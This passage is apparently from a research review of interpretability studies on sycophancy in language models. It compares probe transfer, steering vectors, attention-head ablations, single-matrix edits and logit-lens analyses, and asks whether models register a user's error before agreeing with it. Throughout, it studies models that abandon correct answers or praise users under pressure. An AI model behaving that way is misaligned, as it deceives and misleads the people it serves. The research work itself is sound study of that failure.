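In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) explicitly adopt double dissociation as their standard. They ask whether a model uses the same representation for two kinds of deference. In factual sycophancy, the assistant corrects a false claim, then accepts it after the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the assistant starts out neutral on a matter of opinion, then adopts the user's view.

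The experiment tested Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5-mini wrote the user's opening claim and the assistant's first reply, and the user then objected with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong." The tested model wrote only the final reply. The experiment therefore measures whether a model abandons a position that another model wrote for it, and does not check whether the tested model knew the answer.

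Baez and colleagues trained a probe on each kind of sycophancy and tested it on both. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance. They also built a steering vector from each kind and measured how much each vector could change the rates of both behaviours.

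| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe, AUROC on factual / opinion | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, AUROC on opinion / factual | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, own / other vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, own / other vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |

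In Gemma, the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and are interchangeable. In Llama, they are almost perpendicular, the probes transfer poorly, and each vector works better on its own behaviour. Two behaviours can share a representation in one model and have more distinct representations in another, so a dissociation found in Gemma or Llama may not hold for language models in general.

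Even Llama doesn't meet Baez and colleagues' standard that intervening on one behaviour should leave the other intact. The opinion vector had half as much effect on factual sycophancy as the factual vector did, and the factual vector had about a third as much effect on opinion sycophancy as the opinion vector did. They also found that steering with two separate vectors reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for one combined vector. That is useful in practice, but two vectors would probably do better even if the two behaviours shared a mechanism, because an experimenter who can adjust two strengths has more settings to choose from.

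Gemma's shared representation may partly reflect shared wording. A classifier given only the words of the replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual sycophancy, compared with 0.98 for the probe. For Llama, the figures were 0.88 and 0.91. Baez and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the final reply, after any concession, so a probe could transfer between the two kinds of sycophancy because Gemma apologises in the same way in both.

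Both behaviours are forms of deference, so even clear evidence that they are separate would not show that deference is separate from the search for an answer. The study matters here mainly because it checks geometry against behaviour. Genadi and colleagues relied more on cosine similarity to argue that most attention heads encode truthfulness and sycophancy differently.

### What the angle between two directions shows

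Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well the angle between two probes predicts whether one works on the other's dataset. Working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, they trained probes on statements whose truth was definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical, and on several kinds of lying. They then tested each probe on the other datasets. The ordinary cosine between two probes accounted for 56% of the variance in transfer performance, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data accounted for 98%.

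For probes with weights *a* and *b*, the weighted cosine is

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) × √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Removing Σ gives the ordinary cosine, which treats all dimensions alike. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but in these datasets they varied mainly along fewer than 100. Two probes can point in very different directions in the thousands of dimensions where the activations vary little and still sort the data the same way.

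For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. The probes give almost identical rankings because their weights differ only on the second dimension, which barely varies.

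The weighted cosine is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. If one probe classifies a dataset almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first's should do well too.

Genadi and colleagues report a mean cosine of −0.22 between truthfulness and sycophancy probes. This value is ordinary, and on its own it cannot show that the probes respond to different information. The low cosine that Baez and colleagues found in Llama is more informative because they also tested transfer directly and found it poor.

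Neither cosine is enough to predict the effect of steering, which depends on how later layers respond to a change. Covariance only describes how activations vary in the data. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that, in the theory usually used to justify steering, independent concepts are perpendicular only under a "causal inner product", a different way of measuring angles. The paper also gives a counterexample to independent control, in which three independent concepts share a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be perpendicular, so pushing along one must affect another.

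Two different directions can also have the same effect on behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many geometrically distinct vectors reliably produced the intended behaviour, and did so equally well. Their success therefore did not show which direction, if any, represented the trait.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Parasite Features* and show how an intervention can succeed through a connection that the model does not use. They imagine taking a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects and adding one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. No later part of the model uses this neuron, so the model's behavior does not change. But an experimenter can define a direction that combines the neuron with the direction that controls whether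 a verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along the combined direction then makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb's number.

Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real models, in a grammatical task and in two-digit addition. Their method learns where to swap activations between two runs rather than adding a fixed vector, but their warning is still relevant to any steering direction taken from a probe. One part of the direction might detect that the user has expressed doubt while another part makes the model firmer, with no link between the two when the model runs normally.

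### Why failed transfer does not prove separateness

Ying and colleagues found that a probe for ordinary truth could not detect sycophantic lies. They also showed why this failure does not imply that the model represents the two separately.

To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, first without any opinion from the user. They then asked again as an invented user, such as a mathematician with a PhD from Berkeley, who stated an answer. In the sycophantic examples, the model changed its answer to match the user's. In the matching honest examples, the same user stated the model's original answer, and the model repeated it. The model therefore agreed with the user in both kinds of example.

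Probes trained on ordinary truth reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these pairs, little better than guessing. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also transferred poorly to ordinary truth. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. So a shared direction existed, although training on one kind of truth had not found it. Ying and colleagues think a probe trained on one dataset learns a mixture of general and specific directions, and the specific part can make it perform worse on other datasets.

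The success of the joint probe does not prove that the model uses a shared mechanism either. Ying and colleagues separated general directions from specific ones and steered Llama-3.1-8B along each while it judged answers to 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Most of the specific directions increased this difference, by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced it even more. The model may therefore not use the general direction to produce true answers, even though a probe can read it.

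The effects were also larger on questions where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, and very small where it initially favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the specific directions reinforce knowledge the model already has. This pattern resembles doubling the scores in the one-score example more than adding the same amount to each, so greater confidence is a realistic explanation for some reductions in the flip rate.

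### Separately steering agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for divisions within sycophancy. They distinguished sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, in which the claim is true, and from praise of the user. They then steered the model along a difference-of-averages direction for each behavior.

In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over all layers, and changed neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0 point on average. Steering along the other two directions was similarly selective. Smaller models showed the same pattern, though some side effects were larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points on average and the other behaviours by up to 7.9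 points.

The controlled questions may have made sycophantic and genuine agreement look more separate than they are. Before steering, Qwen agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreeing with the user could have produced both results. Strengthening it could only increase agreement with false claims, because Qwen already agreed with all the true ones. Weakening it would mostly reduce agreement with true claims, since Qwen agreed with so few false ones to begin with.

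A test on TruthfulQA questions largely avoids this problem. In that test, 49.8% of Qwen's answers agreed with a user's misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction moved agreement with misinformation between 45.3% and 52.7%, but agreement with true claims only between 6.0% and 6.3%. Steering along the genuine-agreement direction moved agreement with true claims between 5.3% and 9.1%, but agreement with misinformation only between 49.6% and 50.7%. The effects are small, but each direction mainly changed its own kind of agreement, and both rates could have risen or fallen further.

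Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for the other two behaviours before steering each one, and the effect remained selective. A single "agree with the user" signal is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the result does not show that deference is separate from the search for an answer. The one-score model would also keep agreeing with true claims if it became less sensitive to pressure, because it already answers those questions correctly without the user's help.

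Measurements of the model's internal activations give more direct evidence of what it represents. In Qwen's early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers the directions separated the two behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. The model's internal state therefore differed according to whether the claim it repeated was true, even though it agreed with the user in both cases.

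A direction that separates "18 − 12 = 5" from "18 − 12 = 6" could be detecting false arithmetic, whether or not the model is deferring to the user, which would be a simpler explanation for part of this result. Unsteered Qwen almost never agreed with false sums, so the training examples of sycophantic agreement were presumably written for it rather than generated by it. Ying and colleagues instead collected sycophantic lies from the model they tested, and a probe trained on them still separated lies from honest agreement with an AUROC above 0.95.

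### The evidence of separateness that survives

These probe results are good evidence for part of the persistence claim. While a model agrees with the user, its activations can still carry information about whether the agreement contradicts its own earlier answer. The results do not show that the model has settled on the correct answer, or that a later process stops it from stating that answer.

Steering experiments support a modest claim of independence, that accuracy and resistance to pushback can change separately. No single model yet provides firm evidence for both parts of this claim, because Genadi and colleagues found a clear drop in reversals only in Llama and compared the effects of the two directions only in Gemma. Even firm evidence that each can change without the other would barely help determine whether models find an answer and then decide whether to state it, or make one decision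 with two inputs, because both accounts predict that result.

The relationship between confidence and deference is a further reason for caution. Llama-3.3-70B gave sycophantic answers on 8.5% of the science and mathematics questions that Ying and colleagues used. It did so less often when it was more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. If deference were a separate step that ignored confidence, the rate should have stayed roughly constant. We would expect the rate to fall if the model made a single decision, because a strongly favoured answer would take more pressure to overturn. But we would also expect it to fall if a separate deference step took confidence into account.

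Distinguishing these accounts requires measuring support for the correct answer while the user is applying pressure. If the model makes a single decision, the user's doubt should reduce the correct answer's lead over other answers before the model has chosen between them. If deference is a separate, later step, the correct answer should first gain the same lead it has without pressure, and lose it only when that step begins.

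## Attention heads that register a false claim while the model agrees with it

Pandey makes the strongest published case for the registered-but-overridden account, in which a model registers a user's error but agrees anyway. If the model instead agrees blindly, its activations should look much the same whether the user names Sydney or Canberra as the capital of Australia. If it registers the error, the attention heads that respond to false statements in isolation should also respond to a user's false belief.

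### Finding the shared heads

Pandey tested this prediction on twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, the user gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question in the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" In the other prompts, the model judged whether a statement was true or false without a user expressing a belief. The two sets used different questions, so a head could not rank highly on both just by responding to particular facts.

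For each head, Pandey measured how much its output changed between wrong and right answers, at the last token before the reply:

importance = ‖*W*(*v*(wrong) − *v*(right))‖

Here *v* is the head's average output over all prompts of one kind, and *W* is the matrix that maps this output into the residual stream. The importance is the length of the difference between the two vectors.

Pandey then compared the top √N heads in each ranking, where N is the number of heads in the model. Two random lists of that length would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and its two lists of 15 shared 13 heads. Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% (Phi-4) and 87% (Gemma-2-2B) of their heads, with a median of 67%.

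Some heads are active in almost any task, so Pandey also tried other comparisons in Gemma-2-2B. A question-answering task that still required a judgment of correctness gave the same overlap, 13 of 15. When the task did not require that judgment, the overlap fell to 5.

A head's output can change a lot without affecting the answer. Pandey therefore applied activation patching to one head at a time in three smaller models and ranked the heads by how much patching each one shifted the model's preference. The top 15 heads for each of the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the original method had found 21 shared heads out of 32. The two measures of importance correlated only moderately, at 0.41 to 0.61.

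Path patching is more precise because it replaces only what one head passes to a particular later head or to the output. Pandey measured the effects of 275 such connections in Gemma-2-2B, and the effects on the two tasks correlated at 0.993. Correlations were similar in Phi-4, even though its rankings overlapped the least. This is strong evidence that the two tasks share components in Gemma-2-2B, but the evidence for Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker.

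### The same heads writing in different directions

Pandey also examined agreement on matters of opinion, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", where no answer is factually correct. In five models, many of the same heads ranked highly for opinions, sycophancy and false statements. The number of heads on all three lists was 51 to 1,755 times what chance would produce. These multiples can be large even when few heads are shared. In Gemma-2-2B, three random lists of 15 heads would share only 0.08 heads on average, so four shared heads is 51 times chance.

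However, the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14 in every model tested. Both results can hold because a head can write different vectors in different contexts, and the ranking depends only on their length. For example, if a head's output changes by (3, 0) between true and false statements and by (0, 3) between agreeing and disagreeing on an opinion, both changes have length 3, so the head ranks equally high on both tasks, but the cosine between the changes is 0.

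Shared heads are therefore weak evidence of a shared computation unless the heads also produce similar outputs in both cases. For sycophancy and false statements, the outputs are often similar. Their average cosine similarity over the 20 most important heads ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-8B to 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B. The evidence for alignment was weaker in the residual stream as a whole. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.44, while shuffling the labels produced values of 0.38 or less in 95% of trials.

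In an appendix, Pandey tries to reconcile these results with earlier reports that truthfulness and sycophancy overlap little. Genadi and colleagues had found mostly different directions for the two, and Ying and colleagues had found that truth probes barely detected sycophantic lies. Pandey argues that a trained probe picks up features specific to its task, so two probes can be nearly perpendicular (a cosine of about 0.1) even when the tasks share a signal. Pandey's view is that subtracting one average from another should isolate the shared part.

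This explanation is plausible, and Ying and colleagues offered a similar one, but it doesn't explain Pandey's best evidence of transfer. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained to tell wrong users from right ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.83. That probe was an ordinary logistic regression on the residual stream, the kind that should have failed if the explanation were right.

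Pandey also says the new experiments avoid differences in prompt format by using identical templates for both tasks. However, the templates are identical only within each task. The two tasks still use different questions, "Am I correct?" and "Is the following true or false".

A simpler explanation is that the two papers use "sycophancy direction" for different things. Genadi and colleagues trained their probes to separate conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. Pandey's direction separates users who are wrong from users who are right, regardless of how the model responds. We would expect Pandey's direction to resemble a truth direction, because both come from comparing true claims with false ones. That resemblance would be weak evidence about whether a direction for giving in also resembles a truth direction.

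Chen and colleagues raise much the same objection to the heads. They think the heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion, because Pandey found them by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions. Every prompt in the contrast contains a user's opinion, so subtracting one average from the other cancels out any head that responds equally to all opinions. The method is suited to finding where a model registers an error but poorly suited to finding what overrides that signal, and testing the two-pathway hypothesis requires finding both.

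### Silencing the heads

When Pandey set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result, because zeroing the shared heads raised the score for agreeing, relative to disagreeing, by 3.91 logits, compared with 0.61 for random heads that write equally strongly to the residual stream.

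A model can lose the heads that register falsehood and still judge statements as well as before, possibly because the heads only carry a judgment that other components have made. Pandey found that the top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend to the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, mainly punctuation and template words such as "Am" and "correct", so information about correctness must already be present at those positions. Silencing the heads would then block one route from those positions to the reply, and the model could use another to answer true-or-false questions.

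The 13 silenced heads were also among the 15 whose output differed most between true and false statements. If this explanation is right and Gemma can judge statements equally well without them, a large difference in a head's output is weak evidence that the model needs that head for a task.

Accuracy may also have stayed constant because two changes cancelled out. Suppose that half the statements were true and that silencing the heads made Gemma readier to accept any statement. It would then get more true statements right and more false ones wrong. At 70% accuracy, Gemma could accept at most 60% of false statements, and only if it accepted every true one. Accepting 81% of false statements would limit accuracy to 59.5%, so silencing the heads did affect the two tasks differently. But a general bias towards "yes" could account for part of the rise in agreement. Comparing agreement with correct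 opinions before and after the intervention would show how large that part is.

Other models responded differently. The table shows the effect of removing the shared heads by setting their output to zero or replacing it with its average.

| | Shared top heads | Agreement with wrong opinions | Method | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 15 | 28% | Zero | +53 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 34 | 100% | Zero | −61 points |
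| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 34 | 100% | Average | 0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57 of 72 | 39% | Average | +3.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 of 72 | 3.5% | Average | +3 points |

Pandey cites Qwen3-8B as a second model whose knowledge survives, because its accuracy was 50% both before and after the intervention. On a balanced true-or-false test, 50% is what guessing would produce, and so would answering "true" every time. Accuracy that is already at chance has no room to show a loss of knowledge. (Qwen2.5-32B is a better example, since its accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5%.)

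Qwen3-8B's agreement also moved in the wrong direction, falling from 100% of wrong opinions to 39% when the shared heads were zeroed, so those heads were not helping it to resist the user. Replacing the heads' output with its average gave a null result, which fits Pandey's theory because losing a signal of falsehood should increase agreement, and this model's agreement could not increase. Pandey instead says that the 100% baseline left no room for agreement to fall, but a rate of 100% can only fall. The large drop after zeroing is harder to reconcile with the theory. Zeroing removes a head's constant output along with the part that varies between right and wrong users, and losing the constant part may have disrupted the model.

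Replacing the heads' output with its average had a clear effect in Mistral-7B, but not in either of the 70-billion-parameter models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −10 to +17 points. Pandey argues that larger models spread the computation over redundant components, so others take over when these 57 heads, about 1% of the total, are missing. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey attributes the lack of a clear effect to the low baseline agreement rate of 3.5%. That cannot be the reason, because a low baseline leaves room for agreement to rise, and another intervention raised it by 27 points.

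That other intervention removed the wrong-user direction from the residual stream, regardless of which component wrote it. It also raised agreement in Gemma-2-27B from 10.5% to 100%, which would be expected if many components redundantly write along the same direction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a similar asymmetry between adding and removing directions for several forms of sycophancy. Adding them to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one form and 86% for another, while removing them from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%.

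Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but it weakens the claim that a small set of heads controls deference. If other components can do the same job in a 70-billion-parameter model, the shared heads are only some of the places where the signal appears. Removing a direction may also make it harder for the model to say no, in addition to removing evidence of an error. When Pandey decoded Gemma's direction into words, one end favoured "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other favoured "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Pandey acknowledges not checking how much the intervention damages the model's handling of neutral text.

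### Whether the signal is present when the model gives way

The claim that a model "agrees anyway" is about conversations in which it agrees with the user, but Pandey's head rankings average over all wrong opinions, including those the model rejected. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of them, Llama-3.3-70B more than 96% and Phi-4 about 99%. In these models, a strong signal of falsehood could come almost entirely from conversations in which the model corrected the user.

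It is also unclear whether Gemma-2-2B was being sycophantic in the other 28%. It misjudged 31% of factual statements when no user had expressed a view. If it made mistakes equally often on true and false statements, it would accept about 31% of false ones out of ignorance alone. Pandey's prompts therefore produced no more false agreement than we would expect without social pressure. The usual filter, which keeps only questions the model answers correctly on its own, would rule out ignorance.

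Ying and colleagues' truth probes barely detected sycophantic lies, all of which were cases where the model had abandoned its own answer. They studied a much larger model and tested transfer in both directions, from truth to sycophancy and from sycophancy to truth. Even so, the contrast suggests that part of the transfer Pandey found depends on conversations in which the model did not defer.

Qwen3-8B provides the best evidence for Pandey's view. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set, so its signal cannot have come from conversations in which it resisted. A probe trained on its activations to tell wrong users from right ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. If the model had agreed without registering that the opinions were false, the probe should have found no such signal, so this result is strong evidence against blind agreement in this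 model. But Qwen3-8B also scored only 50% when it judged statements with no user to agree with. It failed to use its information about falsehood in either setting, which points to a general difficulty in turning that information into an answer rather than to an override triggered by the user.

The signal may also be less specific than "this claim is false". Pandey compared tasks in Llama-3.1-8B using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of more interpretable features. Of the 100 features that differed most for each task, the sycophancy and false-statement tasks shared 41. A task on positive and negative film reviews shared 24 with the sycophancy task and 32 with the false-statement task. Pandey accepts that the features are "evaluation-general", with an emphasis on factual correctness. Together with the decoded words, this suggests that the heads may carry a signal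 closer to approval or rejection, which a model could use for a false claim, a bad film or a user's mistake.

Pandey also disabled every attention head in Gemma-2-2B, then restored the shared ones in order of importance. With two heads restored, the model agreed with 58% of wrong opinions, compared with 32% for the intact model on the same prompts. In Phi-4, restoring one head out of 1,600 raised agreement from 1% to 41%. Pandey treats this as proof that the heads are sufficient to produce sycophancy. But silencing the same group of heads in an otherwise intact Gemma also increased agreement. If the heads only signaled that the user was wrong, restoring them should have made the model disagree. Their effect evidently depends on the rest of the network, so a network with no other working attention heads is a poor guide to how they normally operate.

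Pandey also looked for components that push the model towards agreement by disabling 16 MLP layers of Qwen2.5-72B one at a time. Disabling layer 70 had little effect on the shared heads' output, but it reduced the score for agreeing, relative to disagreeing, by 1.72 logits, which divides the odds of agreement by about 5.6. Layer 70 is therefore a candidate for the override, although it might promote "yes" regardless of whether the user is right. The largest effects came from disabling layer 62 or layer 78, either of which increased the score for agreeing by more than 4 logits, so those layers normally favour disagreement. Across all 16 layers, a layer's effect on the shared heads did not predict its effect on the answer. Pandey concludes that the MLP layers influence behaviour through several routes, only some of which pass through the heads.

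### A single MLP matrix

Noël (2026), in *Belief Without Justification*, locates sycophancy in an MLP layer rather than in attention heads. Noël argues that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, makes truthfulness and compliance compete within the same weights. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, changing a single weight matrix made the model much less sycophantic.

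The method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input, *v*, and writes one direction to the output, *u*, with strength σ. Noël shrank the strongest part of the chosen matrix and left the others unchanged. Sycophancy fell steadily as that part shrank, by 31 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

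In a companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël explains that the layer to change can be identified from the weights, without any examples of sycophantic behaviour. The one failure, Mistral-7B-v0.3, was also predictable from the weights, because compliance was spread over many parts of the matrix. Choosing the layer before seeing any behaviour strengthens the result, because it rules out a search over heads and settings that could succeed by luck.

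However, the strongest part of a matrix probably serves more than one purpose. Noël found that shrinking it aggressively also affected the models' other abilities. In Gemma-4-E2B, a milder change both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. Because the effect wasn't limited to sycophancy, it doesn't show that the model has a separate process for deference.

Noël's results can fit an account based on attention heads. These heads could bring evidence of the user's error to the position where the reply begins, and an MLP layer there could turn it into agreement or disagreement. If the MLP matrix did this by overriding the evidence, it would supply the later step that Pandey's theory requires. One test would be to shrink the strongest part of the matrix and measure the output of later shared heads. If that output still differed as much between right and wrong users while agreement fell, the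 matrix would be acting on the answer rather than on the detection of errors.

Other studies disagree about which kind of component matters more. *A Few Bad Neurons* reduced sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both of which Pandey also tested, by retraining only the 3% of MLP neurons that best predicted it. But in *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo studied models that gave way to other AI agents, and they traced the effect to attention in layers 14 to 18, with almost no contribution from the MLP layers. These findings can all be correct. If information passes through several components on its way to the answer, changing any one of them can alter the outcome, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the behaviour originates in the component that was changed.

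Noël's interpretation fits the two-pathway hypothesis less well than the location does. If truthfulness and compliance compete for the same weights in a matrix, that looks more like one decision with two inputs than two separate processes, although the effect of shrinking the matrix is compatible with both.

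## At which layer the correct answer is lost

If a model finds the correct answer and a later component overrides it, the layers before the override should favour the correct answer, even when the model ends up agreeing with a user who is wrong. The logit lens can test this on multiple-choice questions. The prediction has a precedent in an experiment where the model had no user to agree with.

### False examples in the prompt

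Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models worked examples with wrong labels. For instance, they could label every positive review in a prompt "negative" and every negative one "positive", then ask the model to label a new review. They suspected that a model identifies the right label but imitates the examples.

"Overthinking the Truth" applied the logit lens, which reads a prediction from each layer, to eleven models on fourteen classification tasks. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. In later layers the two accuracies diverged, and accuracy with wrong examples declined. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two tasks. Removing all layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong examples from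 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct examples by only 1.5 points.

Late attention heads caused most of the loss in accuracy. Zeroing them helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, while zeroing the late MLP layers made almost no difference. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class and promote those labels. Zeroing these five heads closed, on average, 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones.

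This is the clearest case of a model favouring a correct answer partway through and then dropping it, but it accounts for only part of the accuracy lost to wrong examples. At layer 16, before the late layers acted, GPT-J was already 16 points less accurate with wrong examples than with correct ones, more than half of the final 28-point gap. Removing the late layers also helped much less in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where it raised accuracy by 0.9 points, less than the standard error.

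### Tracking the preference for each option

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in sycophancy. They asked seven models MMLU questions with and without an opening line such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. Claims of expertise barely changed the agreement rate, and third-person wording lowered it. They then examined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B layer by layer.

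At each layer, the logit lens gives a logit for each of the four options. Wang and colleagues rescale these into a Decision Score:

DS(*x*) = (logit(*x*) − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 3 and 1, then B scores (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1 and C scores (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A scores 0.25 and D scores 0.

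The rescaling discards the size of the differences. Logits of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 give the same four scores, even though the model then gives the four options nearly equal probability. A high average score therefore shows that an option usually ranks near the top, but the model may favor it only slightly. If the ranking were random, each option would average about 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. Runs with and without a user opinion diverged at about layers 16 to 19. The correct answer's score rose when the user gave no opinion, but the user's answer scored higher than the correct one when the user gave an opinion. In Qwen2.5-7B, the runs diverged at about layer 22.

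Wang and colleagues also compared the output distributions that the lens gives for the two runs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*) / Q(*x*))

P(*x*) is the probability of token *x* without the opinion, Q(*x*) is its probability with the opinion, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is 0 when the distributions match. In Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed close to 0 through the middle layers and, according to the paper's text, peaked around layer 23. Because the peak came after the shift in Decision Score, Wang and colleagues infer that the model's preference changes first and its internal representations then diverge more deeply.

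The later peak in KL divergence has a simpler explanation. Both runs could be growing more confident in the options they already prefer, which would raise the KL divergence but not affect the Decision Score. Suppose that only two options matter. At one layer, the plain run gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the run with an opinion gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.08. A few layers later, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 in the plain run and the reverse in the other. The divergence is now 2.65, more than thirty times as large, although each run still prefers the same option.

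### A swap at the last layer

To test for causation, Wang and colleagues used activation patching at the layer where the KL divergence peaks. For Llama-3.1-8B they give this as layer 32, the model's last, which conflicts with the earlier figure of 23. Copying activations from the plain run into the run with an opinion reduced agreement by 36%. Copying them in the other direction raised it to 47%.

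They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. However, only a normalisation step and the fixed output matrix follow the last layer, so copying the residual stream there at the answer position also copies the finished answer. The results look like what such copying would produce. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 46% to 49% of wrong opinions when users described their expertise, so 47% is close to its ordinary rate under pressure. If the 36% is a drop in percentage points from about the same level, it leaves roughly 11%. That is about how often a model would agree by chance if it ignored the user and got two-thirds of the questions right.

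Such a swap would succeed no matter where in the model the sycophancy arose. The Qwen2.5-7B experiment has much the same problem, because it used layer 27 of 28. The study's evidence on timing therefore comes from the logit lens, without causal support from the patching.

### An override, or an answer that never formed

Wang and colleagues' analysis shows that when the user has stated an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The opinion prevents a preference that would otherwise have developed. Their abstract describes sycophancy differently, as "a structural override of learned knowledge in deeper layers".

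Both descriptions can be true if "learned knowledge" means the facts stored in the model's weights, because a model can fail to use a stored fact without first retrieving it. But the order claim requires the model to settle on the correct answer in the pressured conversation itself, before it defers. If the user suggests B when the correct answer is C, C's score should climb for a few layers, much as it does without the user's opinion, and fall when B overtakes it. Wang and colleagues found no such climb, which is direct evidence against the order claim, at least for answers the lens can decode.

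However, the analysis behind their curves does not appear to exclude questions that the model could not answer or on which it resisted the user. Averaging could also flatten the peaks if the correct answer led briefly at layer 14 on some questions and at layer 20 on others.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed questions by keeping only those that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly without a user's opinion in the prompt and wrongly with one. They also used probabilities instead of rescaled scores. With or without the opinion, all four options stayed near 25% until layer 16. After that, the correct answer rose sharply in the runs without an opinion, and the user's answer rose sharply in the runs with one. These curves are also averages, but every question in them is a sycophantic reversal, so if the correct answer had regularly taken the lead before losing it, that should be visible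 in the curves.

The lens could still miss a competition between the two answers within the same few layers, because it reads the sum of everything in the residual stream. Suppose that between layers 17 and 19 some heads add 3 to the logit for the correct answer, C, while others add 5 to the logit for the user's answer, B. The lens would show B ahead by 2 and C never leading, even though part of the model had retrieved C. Because both contributions arrive in the same layers, this resembles one decision with two inputs more than a finished answer that a later step withholds.

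The multiple-choice format may also hide an early answer. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a task on film reviews, stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy. A letter has no meaning until the model connects it to an option. A model could represent "helium" in its middle layers before it has worked out that helium is option D, and a lens that compares only the four letters would show a tie. Using open questions and reading out the words of the answer instead of a letter would test this.

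### When the opinion comes after the question

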